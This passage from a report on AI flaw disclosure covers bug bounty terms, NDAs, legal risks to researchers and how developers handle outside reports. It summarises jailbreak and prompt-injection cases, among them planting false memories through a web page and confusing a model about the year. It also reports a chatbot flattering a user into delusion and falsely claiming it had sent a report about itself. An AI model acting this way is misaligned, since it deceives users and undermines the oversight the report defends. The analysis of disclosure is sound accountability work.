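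Google started a separate bounty for AI in October 2025, with bonuses that can raise the top award to $30,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program excludes jailbreaks, prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following someone else's instructions) and alignment problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that Google wants researchers to report harmful content through the feedback buttons in its products.

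Microsoft doesn't normally pay for reports of harmful content either, but researchers can submit them through the same portal as security flaws, under the heading "AI derived harm". Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. Meta limits its bounty for language models to privacy and security problems. These include extracting training data, so Meta might pay for a report of an attack like the one that made ChatGPT output strangers' contact details.

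SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) shares a bug bounty program with the social network X. X's *Program Rules* exclude "model issues" and direct researchers to report them to a safety email address. When Barton-Cooper reported a dangerous jailbreak to that address, he got only an automated reply. SpaceXAI has offered $250 to $20,000 for security flaws. Under its terms, a researcher could recover at most $200 from the company in any dispute over the program.

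OpenAI went further than most in March 2026, when it opened a bounty for safety problems that aren't security flaws. SecurityWeek reports awards of up to $7,500. The program mainly covers agents, AI systems that take actions for a user (OpenAI, 2026). An attack that hijacks someone's agent must work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". If ChatGPT encouraged self-harm in 8 percent of a researcher's tests, he could argue that this led directly to harm. He would have more trouble naming a discrete fix, because the remedy might be to retrain the model.

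The highest payments for behavioral failures go to people who get a model to give dangerous biological information. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) was open only to accepted applicants and offered $25,000, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000.

| Program | Treatment of behavioral failures | Top payment | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Covers hijacked agents, considers direct harm to users case by case, excludes jailbreaks | $7,500 | No terms in the launch announcement |
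| OpenAI biology campaigns | Cover jailbreaks that work across a set of dangerous questions | $25,000 in 2025 | NDA |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Covers universal jailbreaks that give detailed biological information | $35,000 | NDA, even after a fix |
| Anthropic cyber program | Covers jailbreaks that unlock hacking help from Claude Fable 5 | None | Allowed once the researcher and Anthropic agree on timing |
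| Google AI bounty | Excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems | $30,000 | Allowed after reasonable notice |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | Accepts reports of harmful content but normally doesn't pay | $30,000 | Coordinated disclosure |
| Meta bounty | Covers only privacy and security, including extraction of training data | No general maximum, $500 minimum | Allowed after a reasonable time |
| SpaceXAI and X bounty | Sends model issues to an email address | $20,000 | Allowed after X closes the report |

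None of these programs clearly offers payment for reporting the failure that hurt the girl. The researcher could still report it to most of these companies, but he would not be paid.

### NDAs and grades that nobody outside can check

Researchers apply to Anthropic's biology program and sign an NDA before starting work. They may disclose that the program exists and that they took part. They may not disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's consent, although Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. Anthropic decides on awards at its discretion, using an internal rubric. Researchers therefore give up the right to publish before they know whether they will earn anything.

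Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticized these terms in August 2026. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organization what is wrong with it. They think AI companies should have built on coordinated disclosure but instead copied a newer and worse custom, which protects the companies' reputations better than it protects the public.

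They also object that developers grade the findings themselves. A company that advertises how well its model resisted outside testers has a reason to call a successful attack minor, and a finding that one company considers severe may barely interest another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers, and even his organization finds that developers dispute its severity ratings and decide on their own when to fix problems. The two propose that developers publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and that researchers be able to appeal to such an expert. A developer that overruled the expert would need its leaders' approval and would have to include the case in public statistics.

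Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a good case that companies have motive and opportunity to grade findings low, but they cite no finding that an independent expert regraded. Their evidence is mostly their own experience and comments from other researchers, some of whom refuse to sign NDAs. If the best testers stay away, the programs also lose some value to the companies.

Anthropic has published part of the remedy, a draft scale it developed with partner companies for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. The scale scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. Anthropic can raise that level at its discretion but can't lower it, which prevents some self-serving grading. However, Anthropic's staff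 would still choose the four scores, and the scale doesn't cover self-harm or delusions.

The scale would also be a poor basis for payment. For how easily attackers can find a jailbreak, it gives the full score if the method is already public and zero if a trusted researcher has kept it confidential. That is a sensible way to measure danger, but if payment depended on the score, a researcher could earn more by leaking the method before reporting it.

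#### The open cyber program

Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast the biology NDA with the program Anthropic opened in 2026 for jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The program pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and report it to other developers.

They attribute the difference to outside pressure. The US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak, and Anthropic needed to show that it had a credible way to receive such reports. If this explanation is right, government pressure improved the terms for private reporting, so people who want researchers to tell the developer first may need regulators to make that attractive. But the security profession's customs could also explain the terms. Anthropic also supports researchers' right to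 publish ordinary software flaws, and may have extended the same rule to a related subject.

#### When secrecy is reasonable

A biological jailbreak is a strong candidate for secrecy, like the weapons method in the embargo example. Even a method that no longer works on one company's model may work on another's, or help someone find a variant that works. Anthropic also has good reason to keep its test questions secret, since they show what it considers most dangerous.

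These reasons justify hiding methods and answers, possibly for years, but not permanently hiding that a safeguard failed in March and that the company took until June to repair it. Anthropic sets shorter limits for flaws it finds in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of publishing details 30 days after notifying the maintainers of a serious flaw, 45 days for other flaws, or after a patch. A biological jailbreak may need a longer embargo, but the company could still set a date to review the embargo.

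### Selling the finding to someone else

Anthropic has argued that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well. Researchers can also sell to lawful buyers such as 0DIN, a bounty program for flaws in other companies' models run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists prices of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safety guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its weights.

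An investor may pay far more. In 2016 a small security firm called MedSec found flaws in pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical, and in the bedside transmitters that relayed their data. MedSec took the findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, without telling the manufacturer, and agreed to a fee that would rise with Muddy Waters's profits.

Muddy Waters sold St. Jude's shares short: it borrowed shares and sold them, planning to buy them back at a lower price. On August 25 it published a report in which it alleged that St. Jude's devices had serious security flaws, but it left out the technical details of the attacks. The shares fell about 5 percent that day. A hypothetical $50 million short position would earn $2.5 million before costs from a fall of that size, about seventy times Anthropic's largest bounty.

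MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, said she had feared St. Jude would bury the findings or use the courts to silence her firm. St. Jude denied the claims and sued both firms for defamation that September. University of Michigan researchers found that one of the report's demonstrations didn't prove what Muddy Waters said it did. But in January 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, confirmed that an attacker could exploit the transmitter to reach a patient's implant, and St. Jude released a patch. That August, the FDA approved new software for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. It knew of no patients harmed by an attack.

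MedSec had some reason to distrust the manufacturer. In April 2017 the FDA criticized the company for mishandling a 2014 outside security assessment. But patients knew about an alleged danger in their chests for more than four months with no patch available. A private report with a ninety-day deadline might have spared them much of that. MedSec also had a financial reason to make the danger sound as bad as possible, which made its true claims harder to believe.

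A flaw in one chatbot would rarely move the share price of a company as large as Google or Microsoft by 5 percent, so short sellers probably won't buy many findings about AI. Lawyers are more likely to buy them. A firm that represents injured families could pay the researcher by the hour to test the companion chatbot. Professional rules forbid paying an expert witness a share of the winnings, so he would have less reason to exaggerate than MedSec had. But in federal lawsuits, the other side usually can't obtain the work of an expert who won't testify, so the results of his 500 conversations could stay in the law firm's files while teenagers kept using the app.

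### What the law can do to a researcher

Losing access is probably the most common punishment. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief based on a study of seven developers, warns that AI companies often block safety research by imposing restrictive terms or suspending researchers who report flaws. More than 350 researchers and advocates asked the companies for a safe harbor in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A company can suspend a researcher without going to court, and the suspension can end a project overnight. If the companion app's maker closed the researcher's account, he couldn't check whether it had fixed the chatbot.

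The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization and lets some victims sue. In 2021 the Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that people who look up information they are allowed to see don't exceed their authorized access merely because their purpose is forbidden. A researcher who types messages into his own account therefore seems unlikely to violate the act. He would take a bigger risk if the company banned him and he came back under another name.

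The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. Companies can still sue, however, and it's unclear whether a study of self-harm or bias counts as "security" research. Cohen and Sherrets say in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne has urged the department to protect AI research as well.

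The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bars people from breaking technical locks that protect copyrighted works. Security researchers have an exemption, and HackerOne supported a similar one for AI research. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to grant the AI exemption. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' terms of service and account suspensions, which an exemption wouldn't change. So a researcher who got past a model's filters still couldn't be sure copyright law allowed it.

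#### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

A lawsuit over their research can seriously harm a technology company's critics even if they win. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, published reports about hate speech on X. In July 2023, X's parent company sued the group, alleging that it had scraped posts in breach of X's terms and used another organization's login to access data about the platform. The company claimed tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising.

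Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. He found that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and that X couldn't use a contract claim to recover money lost as a result of advertisers reading the reports. The hacking claim failed because X hadn't alleged the kind of technological harm that the CFAA covers. X appealed.

This is encouraging for a researcher who wants to publish embarrassing test results. But Breyer dismissed the state-law claims under a California statute against lawsuits that target speech, and some states have no equally strong law. A company might also do better if it sued over costs that the testing imposed, such as the computing time for thousands of automated conversations. And the nonprofit spent eight months defending itself before it won, whereas a graduate student who received the same complaint might take the paper down.

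#### Evidence that is illegal to keep

With most failures, the researcher should save everything, but the US ban on keeping sexual images of children has no general exemption for research. It covers many AI-generated images as well as photographs.

Under federal law, a person charged with possessing child sexual abuse images has a defense only if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. A researcher who emailed such an image to the developer as part of a report would lose that defense, and prosecutors could treat the email as distribution. The researcher can still record the date, the product and a written description, and report the image to the police or the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives such reports in the United States.

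Researchers have found partial ways around the problem. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University found links to abuse images in a large public dataset used to train image generators. He compared digital fingerprints of the files with those of known images, and a Canadian child protection organization confirmed the matches. But fingerprints can't identify newly generated images. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorized testers check whether models can create abuse images. This would solve the problem for a few approved organizations, but not for outsiders who discover by accident that a model can do so.

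### What a safe harbor covers

Many companies with AI policies promise some protection. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor clause in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18 percent of the others. In its *Terms & conditions*, Meta authorizes testing for the purposes of the CFAA and promises not to sue under that act or the copyright law. However, Meta decides "in its sole discretion" whether a researcher followed the rules.

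Coordinated disclosure relies on a deadline to put pressure on the company, but some of these clauses can give the company control of that deadline. OpenAI's 2024 security bounty terms denied protection to anyone who used "threats, or other tactics to elicit a response under duress". The terms also required researchers to keep a flaw secret until OpenAI authorized publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. A polite email that names a publication date isn't extortion, but a researcher who published on day 91 without permission could lose safe harbor.

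In the same terms, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model behavior, even though it didn't pay for such findings. A company can therefore protect research without deciding how much to pay for each jailbreak.

On January 20, 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), HackerOne tried to make this kind of protection standard. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, a company that adopts HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support the researcher if someone else sues over the work.

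The promise binds only companies that adopt it and covers only AI systems they own or control. That is a serious limit for the companion app. If the app's maker adopted the safe harbor and the model's developer didn't, the researcher would have permission to test the app but perhaps not the model that wrote the replies. The app's maker would have to support him if the developer sued, but it couldn't prevent the suit. It also couldn't legalize possession of abuse images or stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

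The safe harbor also doesn't oblige anyone to pay. As HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains, adopting one doesn't change a program's scope. Under the broader protections that Longpre and his co-authors proposed, developers would have to do more, including giving researchers a way to track their reports.

### Putting the choice in numbers

Let *B* be the bounty and *p* the chance that the company pays it. *C* is what publishing is worth to the researcher's career, *L* is the cost of a legal dispute, and *q* is the chance of one. Each way of reporting is then worth

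$$pB + C - qL$$

Suppose the researcher has a 40 percent chance of winning a $35,000 bounty. Publishing now would be worth $20,000 to him, and publishing after ninety days would be worth $18,000, because someone else may publish first. A legal dispute would cost him $100,000. The chance of one is 0.5 percent under a bounty's safe harbor and 5 percent otherwise.

| Invented figures | Bounty with NDA | Bounty, publish after 90 days | Private report without a bounty, publish after 90 days | Publish at once |
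| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected payment | $14,000 | $14,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Value of publishing | $0 | $18,000 | $18,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected legal cost | $500 | $500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $13,500 | $31,500 | $13,000 | $15,000 |

With these numbers, even a fairly generous bounty can't make up for the NDA. The same bounty is worth more than twice as much if the researcher may publish after ninety days. The NDA would matter less to researchers who care little about publishing, including many professional bounty hunters.

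The companion chatbot's failure belongs in the third column because most bounties wouldn't pay for it. In that column, the researcher loses $2,000 by writing to the company before he publishes, and he might accept that loss to protect teenagers. If the company offered a safe harbor to people who report first, his legal cost would fall to $500 and a private report would be worth $17,500, more than publishing at once. The company could then see his 500 conversations three months before the public did, without paying him, as long as it let him publish afterwards.

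## Do developers act on what outsiders tell them?

A company that receives the researcher's 500 conversations may do nothing with them. Its staff have to read the report, pass it to the right team, agree that the behavior is a flaw and fix it. The process can stop at any of these steps, and the person who sent the report usually can't tell where.

### Getting a report to the right people

Before designing the FLARE-AI form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run four of them, and security agencies, incident databases and similar organizations run the rest. Three of the 12 accept anonymous reports, nine have a way to make reports public, and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organizations. The table shows seven of the 12.

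| Reporting system | Anonymous reports | Sharing with other organizations | Route to publication | Required answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's content form | No | No | No | 6–9 |
| OpenAI's bug bounty form | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Anthropic's vulnerability form | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Google's AI bounty form | No | Yes | Yes | 8–9 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 |
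| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | No | Yes | No | 18–20 |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | No | Yes | 7 |

OpenAI's content form, which is meant for ordinary users, has none of the three features. The mother would probably find this form if OpenAI had built the model behind the companion app. Even a "yes" in the table means only that a policy exists, and staff may rarely use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

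Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations about early versions of FLARE-AI. Nine worked for AI developers and fourteen were academic researchers. People who send reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted detail. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the model's version and whether the person used it through a website, another company's product or a programming interface, but most existing forms collect only the model's name. Academics pointed out that flattery may do little harm to one user but a great deal to society, so the form now has people rate individual and societal harm separately. The list of experts has no category for injured users or their families.

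The finished form starts with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse images. Answering yes to the third ends the submission and displays directions to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, though a thorough report can fill thirty. The reporter can download the report or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The system sends all of them the same report in a format their software can read.

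The mother would answer yes, no and no. She could then send one report to the app company, the model's developer and the AI Incident Database. If she didn't know which model the app used, she could mark it as unknown. But the system uses the model's name to identify the developer, so she would have to guess which developer to add.

Nobody knows yet whether FLARE-AI gets more flaws fixed. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, which helped improve the wording, but Longpre and colleagues leave FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates and the handling of reports to future research. These effects may be hard to measure because the system doesn't store reports centrally. This protects the people who report, but leaves no single record of how many reports were sent and what happened to them.

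A better form also can't help with the later steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of reports reach someone able to assess them, that this person accepts half of those as real flaws, and that the company repairs 40 percent of the flaws it accepts. Then 6 reports in 100 lead to a repair. A perfect form that got every report to the right person would raise that to 20, and whether the other 80 led to repairs would depend on the company's decisions.

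### A stalking victim's notice to OpenAI

A San Francisco woman, identified in court as Jane Doe, found the right addresses and gave OpenAI the details it needed. She alleges that OpenAI did nothing in response.

Doe's ex-boyfriend had come to believe that he had cured sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. According to her complaint, ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs and wrote dozens of reports that imitated psychological assessments of her. One gave him an integrity score of 96 percent and her 26. He sent reports like these to her family, friends and business contacts. Doe can't see his chats, so her account relies on what he sent her and on emails to OpenAI that he copied to her.

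On August 28, 2025, OpenAI shut down his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal that day, but restored the account the next day and apologized. He wrote to the company's trust and safety team to get his paid subscription back, and included a link to a report that named Doe. On August 31 the team answered with advice about logging in to the correct account.

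On November 13, Doe wrote to that team and to customer support. She gave the man's name and email address, called him her stalker, described the reports and asked OpenAI to ban him permanently. Someone from support replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that the company was reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more. Over the next two months the man left her threatening voicemails and sent her and her family a message, encoded with ChatGPT, suggesting that she was dead. Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts. A court found him unfit to stand trial, but on April 8 it ordered his release because the state had been too slow to move him to a mental health facility.

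Doe's lawyers wrote to OpenAI's lawyers that day and sued the next. Their request for an emergency order, Edelson PC's *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), states that the man's account stayed active until they stepped in. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), OpenAI said it had suspended the account on April 8, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe quotes from November. By "the situation", OpenAI may have meant the man's release. Or the people who spoke for the company may not have known about Doe's notice, which would mean it never got past the support desk. OpenAI also said it had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s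 Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs by April 17 and to keep the account suspended until a May 6 hearing on a longer order. Doe had also asked the court to make OpenAI warn anyone else the man seemed to be targeting.

If what Doe says is accurate, this is strong evidence of a private report failing, because she asked OpenAI only to close one account, which it had already closed once. That is much simpler than retraining a model. But someone at OpenAI may have read the chats in November and honestly concluded that they didn't justify a ban. Such chats can be hard to judge. Doe's lawyers cite one titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of violent plans, but in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh guesses that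 it was about the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses.

Volokh also points out that OpenAI may cut off a user whenever it likes, but a judge who orders it to do so may violate the user's right to free speech, especially if the user isn't there to object. OpenAI's lawyers raised this problem at the hearing. The company could therefore have cut off the user in November without the constitutional difficulty that came with the court's order in April.

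The sympathetic reply from OpenAI's support desk is now one of Doe's best pieces of evidence. Other cautious developers might therefore train their staff to act faster or, less helpfully, to send replies that acknowledge nothing.

### Allan Brooks and the support desk

Allan Brooks's report is closer to the mother's complaint than Doe's is, because Brooks reported what ChatGPT had done to him, while Doe reported how a user was using it.

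Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT. The conversations convinced him he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman told his story in the *New York Times* that August. He came out of the delusion after he asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, about the theory and got a skeptical answer.

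He then told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI, and it said it was sending the conversation to the company for review. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analyzed the conversation in October 2025 and found that this was false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to send such a report. A user who believed the chatbot would think he had told the developer, and might never contact anyone who works there.

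Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support desk several times. Adler criticized the replies as generic or irrelevant. Some explained how to change personal settings, although Brooks had described psychological harm. Hill and Freedman reported that a support worker eventually acknowledged a critical failure in the company's safeguards. But neither their article nor Adler's analysis shows that his messages reached anyone who could change the model.

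Adler also ran the conversation through automated tests for unhealthy chatbot behavior that OpenAI had developed with MIT and made public. In a sample of 200 messages, ChatGPT showed unwavering agreement with Brooks in more than 85 percent and told him how special he was in more than 90 percent. The support desk's failure therefore looks more avoidable. Staff could have passed Brooks's account to a colleague to run the same tests in a few minutes, without deciding for themselves whether he was right about the chatbot.

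OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering over the following year, but many people were complaining by then, so there is no way to tell whether Brooks's messages contributed. He sued in November 2025, and the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists his case among those the San Francisco court is handling together with the Raines'. In discovery, his lawyers could ask what OpenAI did with his messages.

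### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Some people who can't reach a company write to the government. Caroline Haskins of *Wired* asked the Federal Trade Commission for the complaints it had received about ChatGPT, and reported in October 2025 that the agency had released 200, going back to early 2023. Most were ordinary consumer complaints, such as being unable to cancel a subscription. At least seven people blamed ChatGPT for delusions, paranoia or a similar crisis. One of them, a mother in Utah, said the chatbot had advised her son to stop taking his medication.

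Several people told the commission that they could not reach anyone at OpenAI. The company's spokesperson, Kate Waters, told Haskins that trained staff read messages to the support desk and pass on serious ones, including to the teams that work on model safety. Both accounts could be true, because a company can escalate some messages and miss others.

The commission doesn't resolve individual complaints. It puts them in a database that law enforcement agencies can search for patterns, but in this case the database held only seven complaints from two and a half years. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. ChatGPT may have harmed only a small fraction of them, but seven complaints can't be more than a small share of the cases that someone might have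 reported.

Experts, too, may get only an automated reply, as Barton-Cooper did when he reported his jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025. The company may have fixed the problem without telling him. A researcher can repeat the test to find out, but someone like Doe can't look inside another person's account.

### Reports that led to fixes

The clearest success involves face analysis rather than chatbots. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. They sent the companies the results before publishing them. All three released new versions within seven months. Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji then repeated the test and added two companies.

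| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Error rate for darker-skinned women, second test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

This is better evidence than most companies' announcements, because outsiders measured the improvement with the same test. In the second round, the companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had named did better than Amazon and Kairos, which they hadn't named. That suggests the first study mattered, although Amazon and Kairos may already have differed from the others. The comparison can't show that a private report would have been enough, because the first study was in the news within weeks.

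Other successes involve language models:

- In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that paying customers could work out part of the hidden contents of OpenAI's and Google's models, for less than $20 in the cheapest cases. They told the companies before publishing, and both changed their programming interfaces to make the attack harder. Longpre and colleagues use a report of this attack to show what FLARE-AI produces.
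- In May 2024 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, told OpenAI that a malicious web page or document could plant false memories in ChatGPT. As Dan Goodin of *Ars Technica* reported, OpenAI closed the report, calling it a safety issue rather than a security problem. Rehberger then showed that an attacker could use such a memory to copy everything the user typed from then on. In September OpenAI released a partial fix.
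- In late 2024 David Kuszmar discovered that he could get dangerous instructions out of ChatGPT by confusing it about what year it was. He had trouble reaching anyone suitable at OpenAI. The news site *BleepingComputer* sent him to the CERT Coordination Center, which got through to the company. By the end of January 2025, OpenAI had made the trick harder to use, though the site's reporters could still get it to work.

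Kuszmar's case supports Longpre and colleagues' belief that a coordinator can reach people whom a lone reporter can't. Rehberger's suggests that how a report is classified can determine whether the developer acts on it. The weakness he described in May was still there in September, but by then he had given OpenAI a reason to treat it as a security flaw, and the security team had an established process for fixing such flaws.

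These reporters were all technically skilled and could demonstrate the problem on request. They mostly reported flaws that an engineer could block with a specific change. The mother has one transcript of a failure that may require retraining, so their results are a poor guide to what she can expect.

A developer's acknowledgment of a report is also weak evidence that it fixed the problem. Ahmed and colleagues reported a method for extracting books from AI systems, and most of the companies acknowledged the report, but the method still worked on some systems ninety days later.

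A trial at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2024 tested what happens when a developer commits itself in advance. Nearly 500 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The process largely followed the one that Cattell and colleagues had proposed, including the independent panel, and the institute paid for the reports that its staff accepted. So a developer can handle many reports about a model's behavior if it sets aside people and money. But an accepted report led to a change in the model's documentation, which for the companion app might mean a clearer warning on a page that a fifteen-year-old is unlikely to read.

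### Why the known cases overstate failure

People whose reports a company handles well have little reason to tell a journalist and no reason to sue. The public therefore hears mostly about the others. Let *f* be the share of reports that a company ignores, *a* the chance that an ignored report becomes public, and *b* the chance that a well-handled one does. The share of publicly known reports that the company ignored is then

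$$\frac{fa}{fa + (1-f)b}$$

Suppose that one in five ignored reports becomes public, but only one in 200 of the others.

| Share of reports ignored | Ignored reports that become public, per 1,000 sent | Other reports that become public, per 1,000 sent | Ignored reports as a share of public cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 50% | 100 | 2.5 | 98% |
| 80% | 160 | 1 | 99% |

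News coverage would look much the same whether a company handled reports well or badly. With these invented numbers, ten public cases would include about eight ignored reports if the company ignored a tenth of all reports, and about ten if it ignored four fifths. If Doe's and Brooks's accounts are right, OpenAI's support desk can fail people with serious complaints, but their cases are almost no evidence of how often it does.

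Companies also repair flaws without telling the people who reported them. Sometimes they can't tell them, because revealing what happened to another user's account would violate that user's privacy, and sometimes their lawyers don't want to confirm in writing that the company knew of a danger. Doe knew only that OpenAI took no action she could see.

Some other distortions make developers look more responsive than they are. Researchers like to announce that their work led to a fix, and companies readily confirm it. People who got no answer and gave up, or who were too ill or ashamed to complain in public, are missing from the record. This may affect chatbot users more than security researchers, who can complain at conferences and on blogs.

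### Figures that would settle it

Developers could answer the question from their own records. The most useful figures would be:

1. the number of reports received each quarter, by type of failure and by whether the sender was a user, a relative or a researcher;
2. the median time until a human being replied, leaving out automated acknowledgments;
3. the share of reports that staff confirmed as real flaws;
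4. the share of confirmed flaws repaired within 30 and 90 days, with a test result from before and after;
5. the share of repaired flaws that came back in a later model.

The third figure matters because many reports are mistaken or duplicate earlier ones. Suppose one company receives 1,000 reports, of which 75 describe real flaws, and repairs 60 of those flaws. Another receives 300 reports, of which 150 describe real flaws, and also repairs 60. The first company has acted on 6 percent of its reports, compared with 20 percent for the second, but it has repaired 80 percent of the real flaws, compared with 40 percent for the second. A company could still improve its score by refusing to confirm difficult reports, so an outside auditor would need to check a sample of the rejected ones.

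Other industries already publish figures like these. Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report how many notices of illegal content they received, what they did about them and the median time they took. It is less clear how far the law covers chatbots, and a conversation that feeds someone's delusions may not count as illegal content. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has published complaints about banks since 2012, including whether the company responded on time. A similar database for AI would have shown whether OpenAI ever answered the people who wrote to the Federal Trade Commission.

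Outsiders could also measure how developers respond. Researchers could send each of ten developers thirty reports of real flaws in its models, record every reply, and repeat the tests after ninety days. Thirty reports per company would estimate the share of flaws repaired only to within about 18 percentage points, but that is enough to distinguish a company that fixes most reported flaws from one that fixes almost none. If the researchers sent half the reports from a university address with full statistics, and the other half from a private email account with a single transcript, they would also learn whether a developer responds to someone like the mother.
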